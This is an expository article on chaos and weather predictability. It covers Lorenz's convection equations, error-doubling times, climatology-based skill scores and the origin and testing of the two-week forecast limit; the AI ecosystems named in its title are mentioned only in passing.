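# Statistical predictability despite unpredictable trajectories: weather, climate and AI ecosystems

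## Chaos, long-run statistics and how forecast skill is measured

A system is statistically predictable when forecasters can predict the average, frequency or spread of a quantity in it, but not the particular course the system will take. Weather and climate are the standard example. Forecasters cannot tell whether it will rain in Amsterdam on a given Thursday next year, but they can say how often it rains there in March, and climate scientists can estimate how that frequency changes as greenhouse gases accumulate. Much of the theory comes from meteorology, particularly from Edward Lorenz (1917–2008) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who found in the early 1960s that very simple equations can have solutions that nobody can forecast far ahead. The theory is relevant to any system in which small differences grow. A recent candidate is the AI ecosystem, a population of AI systems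 that interact with one another and with people in a shared environment.

The *state* of a system is the full set of numbers that describes it at one instant. A *trajectory* is one sequence of states that the system passes through over time. A *statistic*, such as a mean, a variance or the share of days with frost, summarises many states regardless of their order. The temperature at noon on 3 May is part of a trajectory, while the average May temperature over thirty years is a statistic.

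### Lorenz's convection model

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a layer of fluid that is warmer below than above. Warm fluid rises, cools and sinks again, so that the layer overturns in rolls. Three numbers describe the state, and three equations give their rates of change:

dX/dt = s(Y − X)

dY/dt = X(r − Z) − Y

dZ/dt = XY − bZ

X is proportional to the strength of the overturning, and its sign gives the direction the roll turns. Y is proportional to the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid. Z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. Lorenz set s = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28. Here s is a property of the fluid, b reflects the shape of the rolls, and r is the strength of the heating as a multiple of the strength at which overturning begins. Time is in dimensionless units. The equations have no random terms,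 so each state has exactly one future.

Lorenz wanted the simplest system that never repeats itself, and did not expect these equations to resemble real convection under strong heating. He found them in a seven-variable model by Barry Saltzman, in which four variables died away in one irregular solution. Lorenz (2005) later wrote in *The Essence of Chaos* that luck played a part, because Saltzman had given s a value typical of water. With the value for air, about 1, the three equations would have produced periodic solutions.

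The model's three steady states are fluid at rest and steady overturning in either direction, at X = Y = ±6√2 (about ±8.5) and Z = 27. Steady overturning becomes unstable at r ≈ 24.74, so all three states are unstable at r = 28. Lorenz started a run close to rest, at (0, 1, 0), and advanced it in time steps of 0.01. The trajectory soon approached one of the two overturning states and circled it in slowly widening loops. Around step 1,650 it crossed to the other overturning state, circled it once and returned. After that it switched between the two irregularly, sometimes after one circuit and sometimes after several.

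With X, Y and Z as axes, the trajectory traces two thin lobes that seem to merge at the bottom and resemble a butterfly from some angles. This shape is the model's *attractor*, the set of states that the system settles into and then keeps moving among. Runs that Lorenz started well away from the lobes soon reached them. The equations squeeze any small blob of starting states to about 0.00007 of its volume in a single circuit, and the attractor itself has no volume. But the blob flattens into a sheet rather than shrinking to a point, and it stretches along the sheet, so states that began side by side move apart.

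In *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability*, Brayshaw (2018) considers a small box of states around X = 4 and Z = 30, as if instruments had measured X and Z to within 1 but could not observe Y. Some trajectories that start in the box cross to the left lobe while others stay in the right one, so an error of about 1 grows to about 30.

### How fast small errors grow

Lorenz had seen this behaviour before, in an earlier weather model with twelve variables. To examine part of a run more closely, he stopped the computer, typed in numbers it had printed earlier and restarted it. An hour later, after two simulated months, the output looked nothing like the original. *Edward Norton Lorenz* (Emanuel, 2011) explains that the computer stored six decimal places but printed only three, so the retyped state was off by less than one part in a thousand. The differences doubled about every four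 simulated days until, sometime in the second month, the two runs were as unlike as any two states picked at random. This timing is consistent with the doubling rate, since ten doublings take forty days and multiply an error by 1,024.

In 1963 Lorenz argued that irregularity and the growth of errors go together. A system that stays within bounds must eventually come arbitrarily close to a state it has been in before. If its trajectories were stable, meaning that close neighbours remain close, its course after the return would stay near its course after the earlier visit, and its history would repeat, at least approximately, forever. So a bounded system that never settles into repetition must be unstable. In such a system, tiny differences between starting states grow into large ones, an instability called *sensitive dependence*.

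The usual measure of it is the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ. If δ₀ is a very small difference between two states at the start, and δ(t) the difference after a time t, then on average

δ(t) ≈ δ₀e^(λt)

and a positive λ means growth. The *doubling time* T₂ is the time after which δ = 2δ₀. It follows that e^(λT₂) = 2, and therefore

T₂ = ln 2/λ ≈ 0.69/λ.

The four-day doubling time of the twelve-variable model corresponds to λ ≈ 0.17 per day. Lorenz's paper also allows a rough estimate for the three-variable model. He noticed that the height of each peak in Z fixes the height of the next almost exactly, and he replaced the curve that relates them with a simpler rule for numbers between 0 and 1: if the number is below one half, double it; if it is above, double its distance from 1. Each application of the rule doubles a small error and represents one circuit of a lobe, which takes about 0.7 time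 units, so λ is about ln 2/0.7, or roughly 1 per time unit. Frank (2012), in *The nature of prediction (and the prediction of nature)*, ran the three equations ten times from starts that differed by less than one part in a thousand. The ten curves of Z looked like a single curve until about t = 12, some seventeen circuits, and then diverged completely.

Doubling times differ enormously between systems. Frank cites simulations of the solar system in which small errors grow tenfold every ten million years, a doubling time of about three million years. The planets move chaotically, but NASA can still list every solar eclipse up to the year 3000. Whether chaos matters to a forecaster depends on the doubling time, the size of the initial error and how far ahead they are predicting.

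Under the exponential law, the error reaches a tolerance Δ at time t = T₂ log₂(Δ/δ₀). Each halving of the initial error therefore extends the useful forecast by one doubling time, as RealClimate (2008), a blog by climate scientists, points out, and by no more than that even with a perfect model. In the three-variable model, a small enough initial error would still allow a forecast to reach any distance ahead, whereas Emanuel notes that systems with many scales of motion may have a fixed horizon.

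The exponent is also only an average. A small error (x, y, z) in the Lorenz model grows according to linear equations whose coefficients include r − Z and −X, which vary across the attractor. Palmer (2006), in *Predictability of weather and climate*, illustrates the effect with groups of neighbouring starting points. A group from one region all ends in the same lobe, while a group from another scatters over both. Exponential growth also can't continue forever, because no error can exceed the width of the attractor.

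### Different trajectories, equal statistics

Two runs of the model that start from almost equal states thus soon differ even in which lobe they are in. Frank then divided the range of Z from 0 to 60 into 100 boxes and counted how many time steps a long run of the same model spent in each. The histogram did not depend on the starting state. The mean of Z, its standard deviation and anything else that depends only on this distribution are therefore predictable, although the value of Z at a distant moment is not. Lorenz had opened his 1963 paper with a similar remark, that turbulent fluids often have regular statistics even though their details are irregular.

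His simplified rule for the peaks shows why. If many starting values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rule is applied once to each, the values that land in any interval of width w come from two intervals of width w/2, one in each half of the range. The rule therefore leaves the even distribution unchanged.

If the starting values instead lie in a tiny interval, as after a precise measurement, every step doubles the interval's width. After about ten steps, an interval of width 0.001 covers practically the whole range. This stretching ruins a forecast of the trajectory, but it also removes the influence of the starting point on the statistics.

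A single long run comes to the same distribution. Its later stretches have almost nothing to do with its early ones, so averaging along the run is much like averaging over many separate starts. In symbols, the time average of a quantity f,

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ f dt,

approaches a number that does not depend on the initial state as T grows. The order in which the run passes through the regions of the attractor depends on the start, but the share of time that it spends in each region does not. Mathematicians call this property ergodicity. It concerns long runs: over a handful of circuits, two histograms can still look quite different.

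Frank's "any initial condition" is slightly too broad. A run that starts exactly in steady overturning stays there, and Lorenz's analysis points to infinitely many periodic trajectories, each with its own statistics. But all these solutions are unstable, and they are so sparse among the possible states that a randomly chosen starting point will miss them.

A more serious limitation is that chaos alone does not guarantee the same long-run statistics from every starting state. Frank repeated the experiment with r = 24.1, about one seventh lower. Most starting states still led to irregular motion, but others led to steady overturning, which is stable here because r is below 24.74. The same equations with the same constants therefore have two different long-run histograms, and the starting state determines which one a run produces. An observer who had seen only irregular runs would have no reason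 to suspect the other outcome. Independence from the starting state has to be established separately for each system, by proof where possible and otherwise by long runs from widely different starting states.

### Climatology, saturation and the anomaly correlation

When long-run statistics are stable, forecasters can use them to make a forecast without knowing today's state. Meteorologists call this forecast *climatology*. For the temperature in London on 15 January, it is the distribution of mid-January temperatures over past decades, or the mean of that distribution if the forecast must be a single number.

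A more elaborate forecast is worth making only if it does better than this. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian reference page, defines *skill* as accuracy relative to an unskilled reference, which may be random chance, persistence (the assumption that conditions will not change) or climatology. Climatology is the natural reference for judging how far ahead a forecast can be useful, because it is what remains once information about the present no longer helps.

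Let a quantity x have mean μ and variance σ². A forecast that always gives μ has a mean-square error of E[(x − μ)²] = σ², where E stands for the average over many cases. Now draw two states x and y independently from the same distribution. Their mean-square difference is

E[(x − y)²] = E[(x − μ)²] + E[(y − μ)²] − 2E[(x − μ)(y − μ)] = σ² + σ² − 0 = 2σ².

The last term vanishes because x and y are independent. A model run that has lost all connection with the real weather, but varies as much, is also an independent draw. Its mean-square error therefore stops growing at 2σ², which is a root-mean-square error of √2σ. At this point, called *saturation*, forecast errors are as large as the typical difference between two randomly chosen states. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts gives the same figure in its user guide (ECMWF, 2015), which states that errors approach a ceiling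 41 per cent above the error of always forecasting the climatological average. Persistence forecasts and random guesses from climatology reach the same ceiling.

At long lead times, a detailed forecast from a good model can do worse than a plain average because it still puts storms in specific places. When a storm arrives somewhere else, the error counts twice, once where the storm was forecast and once where it occurred.

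Forecasters often express the same relation as a correlation. They subtract the climatological average from both the forecast and the observation, then correlate the two resulting maps of *anomalies*. Without the subtraction, a poor forecast could score well merely because winters are colder than summers. If both anomalies have variance σ² and the *anomaly correlation* is ρ, the expansion above gives a mean-square error of 2σ²(1 − ρ).

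| Anomaly correlation | Mean-square error | Root-mean-square error, climatology = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.4σ² | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.8σ² | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | σ² | 1 |
| 0 | 2σ² | 1.41 |

The customary threshold for a useful forecast is 0.6. It comes from experience, because forecasters found that forecasts scoring down to about this value still have some skill for the largest weather patterns. ECMWF's *Forecaster User Guide* still includes the threshold in its edition for products after May 2026. The guide reports that ECMWF's main single forecast typically falls to 0.6 around day 8 or 9, and the average of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starts) around day 10.

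When ρ is between 0 and 0.5, the forecast anomalies still correlate with the observed ones, but the error is larger than that of climatology. A forecaster can use the information in such a forecast by shrinking its anomalies towards zero. Multiplying them by ρ reduces the mean-square error to σ²(1 − ρ²), which never exceeds σ². With ρ = 0.3, the raw forecast has an error of 1.4σ² and the shrunken one 0.91σ². For the same reason, a model that simulates too little variability can get a misleadingly low error. ECMWF considers such damping a fault in a model but an advantage in a forecast processed for users.

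Scores also depend on the day's weather. When a stationary high blocks the usual westerly winds, anomalies are large, and the correlation can be high even though the root-mean-square error is poor. When the westerly flow is near average, anomalies are small, and the correlation tends to be low even if the error is small. Comparing forecasting systems therefore requires averaging scores over many cases.

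Both measures score a single predicted value. When a forecast is a probability distribution, Palmer compares it with the climatological distribution and calls the quantity predictable if the two differ sufficiently. A sufficient difference can be one that is statistically significant or one that is large enough to change someone's decision. His example is an aid agency concerned about a disease that becomes prevalent only when some climatic variable exceeds a critical value. A forecast for the coming season may barely differ from climatology overall but still give a low probability of exceeding that value, so the agency can send its scarce resources elsewhere.

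## The predictability horizon

The predictability horizon is the lead time beyond which a forecast of the trajectory has no skill. Whether better observations could extend it indefinitely depends on how the smallest errors grow. Two different claims about this growth are called the "butterfly effect". The first, sensitive dependence, sets no upper limit on the horizon, because a smaller initial error takes longer to become large. The second, the *finite-horizon butterfly effect*, is the much stronger claim that shrinking the initial error towards zero cannot extend the horizon past a fixed time.

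Durran, Weyn and Gingrich (2017), in *Upscale and Downscale Error Growth*, trace the weaker claim to Lorenz's three equations of 1963 and the stronger one to a paper he published in 1969. They also quote an older version of the image, from an 1898 book review in which W. S. Franklin wrote that a grasshopper's flight in Montana might divert a storm from Philadelphia to New York.

### The horizon under exponential growth

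Written with the Lyapunov exponent λ, the exponential law puts the horizon for an initial error δ₀ and a tolerance Δ at

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

With a doubling time of three days, λ = (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.23 per day, and a tenfold cut in δ₀ extends the predictability horizon by (ln 10)/λ, or about ten days. If observers know today's temperatures to within 1 °C and users can tolerate an error of 4 °C, the forecast is useful for two doublings, or six days. Cutting the initial error to 0.1 °C would extend this to about 16 days, 0.01 °C to 26 days, 0.001 °C to 36 days, and so on without limit.

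The formula assumes that λ is the same for every error, however small. This is doubtful for the atmosphere, where very small errors can sit in very small structures, which change quickly. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, pointed out that the models with doubling times of several days did not explicitly include squall lines, thunderstorms or dust whirls, whose amplitudes should double in hours, minutes or less. Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, also note that early predictability studies appeared to show that every cut in the initial error would allow longer forecasts, but only because their models left out the scales at which errors grow fastest.

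### How errors climb from small eddies to large ones

*Atmospheric predictability* (Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues, 2019) restates Lorenz's 1969 division of fluid systems into two classes. In the first, forecasters can make the error at any chosen future time as small as they like by making the initial error small enough. In the second, the error at that time stays above some minimum unless the initial error is zero. If T(δ₀) is the predictability horizon for an initial error of size δ₀, then as δ₀ approaches zero, T(δ₀) grows without limit in the first class but remains below a fixed value in the second. Both classes are deterministic, so a forecast with no initial error would stay accurate forever. But an observer with imperfect instruments could not distinguish a system of the second class from one with a random element.

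A short calculation shows how a fixed horizon can arise. The atmosphere contains eddies of many sizes. Its kinetic energy spectrum E(k) gives the energy at each wavenumber k, which is inversely proportional to eddy size, so a large k means small eddies. Eddies near wavenumber k have a size of about 1/k and a typical speed of about (kE)^(1/2). Dividing size by speed gives the *turnover time*, in which the fluid in an eddy travels a distance equal to the eddy's size:

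τ(k) ~ (1/k)/(kE)^(1/2) = [k³E(k)]^(−1/2).

E is in m³/s² and k is in 1/m, so k³E is in 1/s² and (k³E)^(−1/2) is in seconds. Leung and colleagues note that no other combination of k and E has the dimension of time.

Now suppose that a forecaster knows all the large eddies perfectly but has the smallest ones completely wrong. The wrong eddies carry and distort the eddies twice their size, and the argument assumes that after about one turnover time these are wrong too. They in turn spoil the next size up. If k_L is the wavenumber of the largest eddies, and the initial error sits in eddies 2^N times smaller, the error has taken over the whole flow after about

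T = τ(k_L) + τ(2k_L) + τ(4k_L) + … + τ(2^N k_L).

Better observations confine the initial error to smaller eddies, which adds terms to the end of this sum. The horizon is finite if the sum converges as N grows.

That depends on how steeply the energy falls towards small scales. If E(k) is proportional to k^(−p), then k³E(k) is proportional to k^(3−p) and the turnover time is proportional to k^(−β), where β = (3 − p)/2. Each term is therefore 2^(−β) times the one before.

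For p = 5/3, the slope aircraft measure at scales below a few hundred kilometres, β is 2/3 and each term is 0.63 times the one before. The sum converges to 1/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 times the turnover time of the largest eddies. For p = 3, β is zero and all the terms are equal, because small eddies take as long to turn over as large ones. The sum grows in proportion to the number of terms and has no limit. The table also includes an intermediate slope that Lorenz tried.

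| Eddy sizes in the sum, each half the last | T for p = 5/3 | T for p = 7/3 | T for p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.43 | 3.32 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.68 | 4.37 | 10 |
| 20 | 2.70 | 4.80 | 20 |
| No limit | 2.70 | 4.85 | Infinite |

With p = 5/3, observing eddies a thousand times smaller (ten further halvings in size) raises the predictability horizon from 2.68 to 2.70 turnover times of the largest eddies. If the largest eddies turned over in six days, the gain would be about four hours.

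Lorenz reached the result numerically. He divided the flow into 21 bands of scale, from 40,000 km down to 38 m, and wrote linear equations for the average energy of the error in each band. The spectrum determines how strongly errors in one band force errors in another. When the error in a band reached its maximum, or saturated, he held it there and let the others keep growing. The intervals between the saturation of one band and the next shrank roughly as 2^(−βK), where K numbers the bands from large to small, with β = 2/3 for the −5/3 spectrum and 1/3 for the −7/3 spectrum. By extrapolation he expected β = 0, and hence no fixed horizon, for a −3 spectrum. *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates* (Shen, Pielke and Zeng, 2024) attributes the derivation from turnover times to Douglas Lilly in the early 1970s, and gives 16.8 days as the horizon Lorenz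 calculated for his largest scale.

Durran and colleagues found the same kind of diminishing returns in simulated thunderstorms. They ran many six-hour simulations on a 1 km grid, identical except for slight variations in the moisture near the ground. When they reduced these variations to one fifth of their size, the errors took 50 minutes longer to reach the same degree of saturation. A second fivefold reduction added only 20 minutes. With a constant λ, the two gains would have been equal. If the gains kept shrinking at this rate, all further reductions combined would add less than 15 minutes, though two values are too few to establish such a pattern.

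### Objections to the 1969 argument

Lorenz's model uses equations for two-dimensional flow, which develops a −3 spectrum when forced at large scales, but the results he emphasised assume a −5/3 spectrum. In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows with many scales of motion*, Rotunno and Snyder (2008) call this mismatch the primary objection to the model. They addressed it by extending the model to the surface quasi-geostrophic equations, which are mathematically similar to the two-dimensional ones but produce a −5/3 spectrum. The extended model gave limited predictability for surface quasi-geostrophic flow and unlimited predictability for two-dimensional flow with a −3 spectrum, so predictability depends much more on the slope of the spectrum than on the choice of equations.

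The real atmosphere's spectrum has both slopes, close to −3 at the scale of large weather systems and close to −5/3 at smaller scales. Leung and colleagues explain that only the range just above the scale at which viscosity damps the motion determines whether the horizon is finite. The −3 range adds a few equal terms to the sum, which lengthen the horizon but cannot make it infinite. Lorenz had assumed a −5/3 slope at the largest scales as well, so his estimate of 16.8 days is less certain than his conclusion that a limit exists.

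A theorem about fluids seems to contradict even that conclusion. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of a viscous fluid, and Olga Ladyzhenskaya proved that in two dimensions every starting state has exactly one solution, which depends continuously on the start. If w is the difference between two solutions, then

‖w(t)‖ ≤ L(T)‖w(0)‖ for all times t up to T,

where ‖w‖ measures the overall size of the error and L(T) is a finite number. To keep the error below ε until time T, a forecaster needs only an initial error smaller than ε/L(T). Since T can be any time at all, there is no fixed horizon, whatever the slope of the spectrum.

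Leung and colleagues resolve the conflict by examining the size of L(T). It grows exponentially with a measure of the flow's velocity gradients, which contains the integral of k^(2−p) over all the wavenumbers that a model resolves. As resolution improves, the integral soon stops growing if p is greater than 3, but if p is less than 3 it keeps growing until the model resolves eddies small enough for viscosity to smooth them out. Until then, the initial error would have to shrink exponentially with improving resolution to offset this growth, but moving the error into smaller eddies shrinks it only as a power of their size. Weather models would have to become at least seven or eight orders of magnitude finer to resolve eddies that small, so the horizon is finite in practice, although the equations formally permit forecasts of any length. Mathematicians have not yet settled whether a comparable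 theorem holds for three-dimensional flow.

The finite-horizon claim is therefore not strictly true for a viscous fluid when errors are arbitrarily small. Below the viscous scale there are no faster eddies, so the exponential formula applies again, and each tenfold cut in the error extends the forecast by the same very short time. If errors in the smallest eddies doubled every second, a forecaster would need about 26,000 successive tenfold cuts to gain one day.

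Lorenz expected β = 0 for the −3 spectrum, but when Leung and colleagues solved his equations for this case, they found β = 0.05. They then simulated two-dimensional flow directly, in five pairs of runs, each pair differing only by a small-scale error at the start, and found β = 0.24. Both values imply a finite horizon. If the turnover times shrank at these rates, their sum would be about 29 times the largest term for β = 0.05 and 6.5 times for β = 0.24. They could not explain the disagreement with Lorenz, but it has little bearing on the atmosphere, whose small scales follow the −5/3 slope.

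Shen and colleagues object that the sum of turnover times converges only because each wavenumber is twice the last. If the wavenumbers instead rise in equal steps (k_L, 2k_L, 3k_L, …), the turnover times are proportional to 1, 2^(−2/3), 3^(−2/3), …, and their sum is infinite even for a −5/3 spectrum. They conclude that the finite horizon depends on how the spectrum is divided. In the open review of *Revisiting Lorenz's and Lilly's Empirical Formulas for Predictability Estimates*, an anonymous referee replied that the steps must follow from the physics. Turnover time follows a power of the scale, so only steps proportional to the scale take the same number of local turnover times. An error needs less than a whole turnover time to spread from eddies of 1,000 m to eddies of 1,001 m, but a sum over equal steps includes a whole one for each such move. The same reasoning explains why energy in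 a turbulent fluid reaches the smallest eddies in a finite time.

The referee's reply seems right about convergence. Another of their criticisms still stands, that the saturation times in Lorenz's tables do not reliably follow the factor 2^(−2/3). A turnover time also differs from the interval between two saturation times. These points affect how many days the limit is more than whether a limit exists.

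A small enough initial error has much the same effect whatever its scale. Lorenz noticed this in 1969, and Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric Predictability*, drew attention to the neglected result. Because large-scale winds are so much stronger, a 1 per cent error in motions 28,000 km across is about as large in absolute terms as a 100 per cent error in eddies of 38 m. In a flow with a −5/3 spectrum, the large-scale error spreads quickly down to the smallest eddies and then grows back to larger scales, as if it had begun in those eddies. In thunderstorm simulations by Durran and colleagues, moisture variations with wavelengths of 8 km and 128 km produced the same degree of saturation after five hours.

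The errors they observed grew at all scales simultaneously, so they seemed to spread less from small scales to large than the 1969 argument suggests. *Upscale versus "Up-Amplitude" Growth of Forecast-Error Spectra* (Rotunno et al., 2023) cites a high-resolution global model in which errors near the equator behaved similarly. Durran and colleagues nevertheless attribute the finite limit of predictability to upscale growth. In their simulations, errors reached large scales sooner when the grid was fine enough to contain small, fast motions. But the priorities for observing systems change, because a 10 per cent error in winds at scales of 200–400 km is about as large as a 50 per cent error at 2–4 km and may well be easier to reduce.

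*Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) is the one paper that reaches the opposite conclusion to Lorenz's. It reports that in two-dimensional flow without viscosity, the full nonlinear interaction of many eddies can make the large-scale motion more predictable. But this result concerns two-dimensional flow, where a steep spectrum already favours long forecasts.

The predictability limit in Lorenz's 1969 model depends heavily on the energy spectrum. In the original version, motions of 625–1,250 km were slightly predictable after one day and unpredictable after a day and a half. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* (Shen, Pielke, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) recounts how Lorenz recognised in 1984 that this did not fit the behaviour of a real forecast model. He therefore repeated the calculation with a gap in the spectrum, a range of scales containing little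 energy. With the gap, the same motions were moderately predictable after four days and became unpredictable only after six.

### The origin of the two-week figure

Shen and colleagues show that the two-week limit is three years older than the 1969 paper meteorologists often cite as its source, and that it has a different basis. In the 1960s the planners of the Global Atmospheric Research Program, an expensive international project to observe the whole atmosphere, needed arguments for funding it. Jule Charney, who led the planning committee, persuaded them to first investigate how far ahead forecasts were feasible. The committee used the three global models that then existed to compare runs from slightly different starting states.

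Errors did not grow at all in Cecil Leith's model, but they doubled in ten days in Joseph Smagorinsky's and in five days in Yale Mintz's. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* (Shen et al., 2024) adds that the flow in Smagorinsky's model was nearly periodic for the first thirty days, then became more irregular, with errors doubling in six or seven days. The real atmosphere is not nearly periodic, which was a reason to discount the slow early growth. Mintz's five-day doubling time became the generally accepted value, and in 1966 Charney and his colleagues put the limit at about two weeks in winter and somewhat longer in summer.

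With a five-day doubling time, an error doubles 2.8 times in two weeks, growing about sevenfold. Whether that is tolerable depends on the error's initial size and on the user, so the doubling time alone does not set the limit at exactly two weeks. Lorenz later recalled that a five-day doubling time made one-week forecasts look promising and one-month forecasts almost hopeless, so two weeks was the borderline. In the committee's own runs, the Northern Hemisphere lost all predictability only after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the kind of initial error.

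Later estimates of the limit did not simply follow the doubling time:

| Study | Doubling time of small errors | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Charney and colleagues, 1966 | 5 days | About two weeks in winter |
| Smagorinsky, 1969 | 3 days | At least three weeks |
| Lorenz, 1969 | 2–3 days | Perhaps three weeks |
| Lorenz, 1975 | 2–4 days | A few weeks |
| Lorenz, 1982 | 1.85–2.4 days | Nearly two weeks |

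Smagorinsky's doubling time was shorter than the committee's, but his limit was longer. This is possible because the horizon also depends on the initial error and the tolerance, and because errors grow more slowly as they approach saturation. The limits are also defined differently, with some referring to the last trace of predictability and others to forecasts that are still better than guesswork. Shen and colleagues compare the two-week limit to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, because they regard both as empirical extrapolations rather than fundamental physics. The comparison fits the two-week figure better than it fits the finite-horizon argument, which gives a physical reason for some limit to exist.

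Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, combined that argument with the doubling times from global models. Errors in the smallest scales reach their maximum within a fraction of a day. Within about a day they cause errors of roughly 1 °C and 1 m/s in the larger scales, even if observers knew those scales perfectly at the start. These errors then double every three days, as if they had been there from the beginning. The exponential formula therefore applies after the first day, but better instruments cannot reduce δ₀ below a certain level. Lorenz therefore expected an absolute limit of a few weeks for day-to-day weather forecasts.

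### Upper and lower bounds from real forecasts

By 1982 Lorenz could estimate the limit from operational forecasts. He used the one- to ten-day forecasts that ECMWF issued daily for the hundred days from 1 December 1980 to 10 March 1981. He examined the height at which air pressure falls to 500 millibars, roughly halfway through the atmosphere by mass.

His lower bound on predictability was the skill that forecasts already had. For the upper bound, he needed to know how fast errors would grow if the model were perfect, and he realised that ECMWF had already done the necessary computing. Yesterday's one-day forecast for today differs slightly from today's analysis, the best estimate of the actual state. Running the model forward from both gives a two-day and a one-day forecast for tomorrow. The difference between these forecasts shows how much the original difference grew in a day under the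 model's own equations, with no contribution from model faults. Comparing forecasts for later days shows how it continues to grow.

The smallest differences, about 25 m in height, took 3.5 days to double. Larger ones grew more slowly and levelled off near 110 m. To estimate the doubling time of very small errors, Lorenz assumed that the error E follows

dE/dt = aE − bE².

The first term gives exponential growth, and the second slows it as the error approaches its maximum. If E is expressed as a fraction of that maximum, the equation has the solution

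E/(1 − E) = e^(a(t − t₀)),

where t₀ is the time at which the error is half its maximum. The ratio E/(1 − E) thus keeps doubling at a constant rate even after E itself has slowed. As the error rises from one third to two thirds of the maximum, the ratio goes from 1/2 to 2, which is two doublings, and in the data this took about five days. A more careful fit gave a doubling time of 2.4 days for small errors.

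Actual forecast errors grew faster than this, so the model could still be improved. Lorenz then adjusted the forecasts so that each component of the height field had the correct average and variability, and the doubling time fell to 2.16 days. The doubling time was 1.85 days for the Northern Hemisphere alone, where observations were denser and it was winter. The gap between actual and ideal error growth narrowed at each step.

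By the last of these estimates, a better model could eventually make ten-day forecasts as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, and 13.5-day forecasts as good as the ten-day ones, without any improvement in one-day forecasts. Halving the one-day error would add another two days, or about one doubling time. How many times forecasters could repeat the halving depends on the finite-horizon argument, which the ECMWF data could not settle because they put no upper limit on how long the error could take to grow to its one-day level at the time. Lorenz suspected that small-scale weather limits how small the one-day error can get, but he thought that forecasters were still far from that limit.

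He concluded that forecasts better than guesswork appeared possible nearly two weeks ahead, but that skilful forecasts of particular weather patterns a month or more ahead still appeared impossible. For those longer ranges, he recommended predicting weekly or monthly averages and other statistics. He cautioned that a hundred days from one winter was a small sample, and that results for pressure heights might be quite unrealistic for tropical clouds and rain.

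Lorenz's upper bound also assumes that errors in the model grow as fast as they would in the real atmosphere. More realistic models had tended to give shorter error-doubling times, down from five days in 1966 to about two in 1982. Lorenz described the pessimistic possibility that this trend would continue. Better models would then still improve forecasts, but they would also shorten the estimated limit of predictability, leaving only modest gains at long range.

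## Is two weeks a true limit?

The two-week figure came from coarse global models of the 1960s, and the argument for a fixed horizon came from simplified equations of turbulence. Researchers have since tested both with far more detailed models and, from 2023, with neural networks trained on past weather records. Whether two weeks is a true limit depends partly on the kind of predictability. *Intrinsic predictability* is how far ahead forecasters could predict the weather with a nearly perfect model and nearly perfect knowledge of its present state. *Practical predictability* is how far ahead they can predict it with the models and observations they have.

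Practical predictability has improved steadily. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, put it at about ten days for day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes, up from seven days three decades earlier. Hurricane forecasts improved at a similar pace. Five-day forecasts of Atlantic storm tracks had smaller errors in 2016 than two-day forecasts had in 1990. Better models and observations could continue this trend, but they cannot change the intrinsic limit, if there is one.

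### Twin experiments

Because no perfect model exists, researchers estimate intrinsic predictability with a *twin experiment*. They run a model, change its starting state slightly and run it again, treating the original run as the real weather and the altered run as the forecast. The same model produces both, so all the forecast error comes from the altered start. The horizon is the time at which this error saturates. Charney's committee used this method in 1966, but for decades global models remained too coarse to simulate the thunderstorms in which small errors grow fastest.

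Zhang's team used ECMWF's operational model, which had a grid spacing of about 9 km. They ran groups of ten 20-day forecasts from six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the ten starting states differed by as much as ECMWF's real uncertainty about the weather on that day. In the other, they differed by a tenth as much, which the team regarded as nearly perfect knowledge. This reduction extended skilful forecasts by up to five days, to about 15 days, but helped much less with thunderstorms and other small-scale weather. As a check, the team also ran forecasts with an American model on a 3 km grid, but only one pair, because more would have taken too much computing.

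A cold surge in early January 2016 illustrates the loss of predictability. Temperatures in most of northern Europe fell more than 5 °C below normal, and ECMWF's 15-day forecast from 24 December did not predict it. A twin forecast, whose starting state was altered by a tenth of the usual uncertainty, predicted slightly above-normal temperatures in northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States. Zhang and colleagues found each of the altered 15-day forecasts almost indistinguishable from a random draw from climatology.

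In *Predictability limit*, Penn State's account of the work, Zhang said the team believed it had found the ultimate limit, about two weeks on average. The experiment alone does not establish this. Cutting the initial error tenfold gained five days, or about 1.5 days for each halving. If the error's doubling time is constant, another tenfold cut would add another five days, but near a fixed limit it would add much less. The experiment compared only two sizes of initial error, which is too few to tell these cases apart, so the claim of an intrinsic limit also depends on the 1969 argument that small scales bring diminishing returns.

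Falko Judt of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research provides more direct support for that argument. *A global high-resolution predictability experiment using MPAS* describes his twin experiment, a pair of runs with a uniform 4 km mesh over the whole globe. *Insights into atmospheric predictability through global convection-permitting model simulations* (Judt, 2018) reports that error growth before day 2 resembled that in turbulence with a −5/3 spectrum, for which the 1969 argument gives a fixed horizon. Between days 2 and 13, the errors grew through baroclinic instability, the process by which temperature contrasts between the tropics and the poles feed storms, and their growth resembled that in turbulence with a −3 spectrum. Judt considered this a confirmation that the limit is finite and estimated it at two to three weeks for the global average. One pair of runs is thin evidence,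 but the fast early growth is what a fixed horizon requires.

The horizon also varies with latitude. *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes and polar regions* (Judt, 2020) reanalysed the same runs and found an intrinsic horizon of more than 20 days in the tropics, compared with a little over two weeks in the middle latitudes and polar regions. Today's practical forecasts do not show this tropical advantage. *Scales of predictability at different latitudes* concludes that tropical regions lack short-term predictability and need forecasting methods that draw on long-term statistics.

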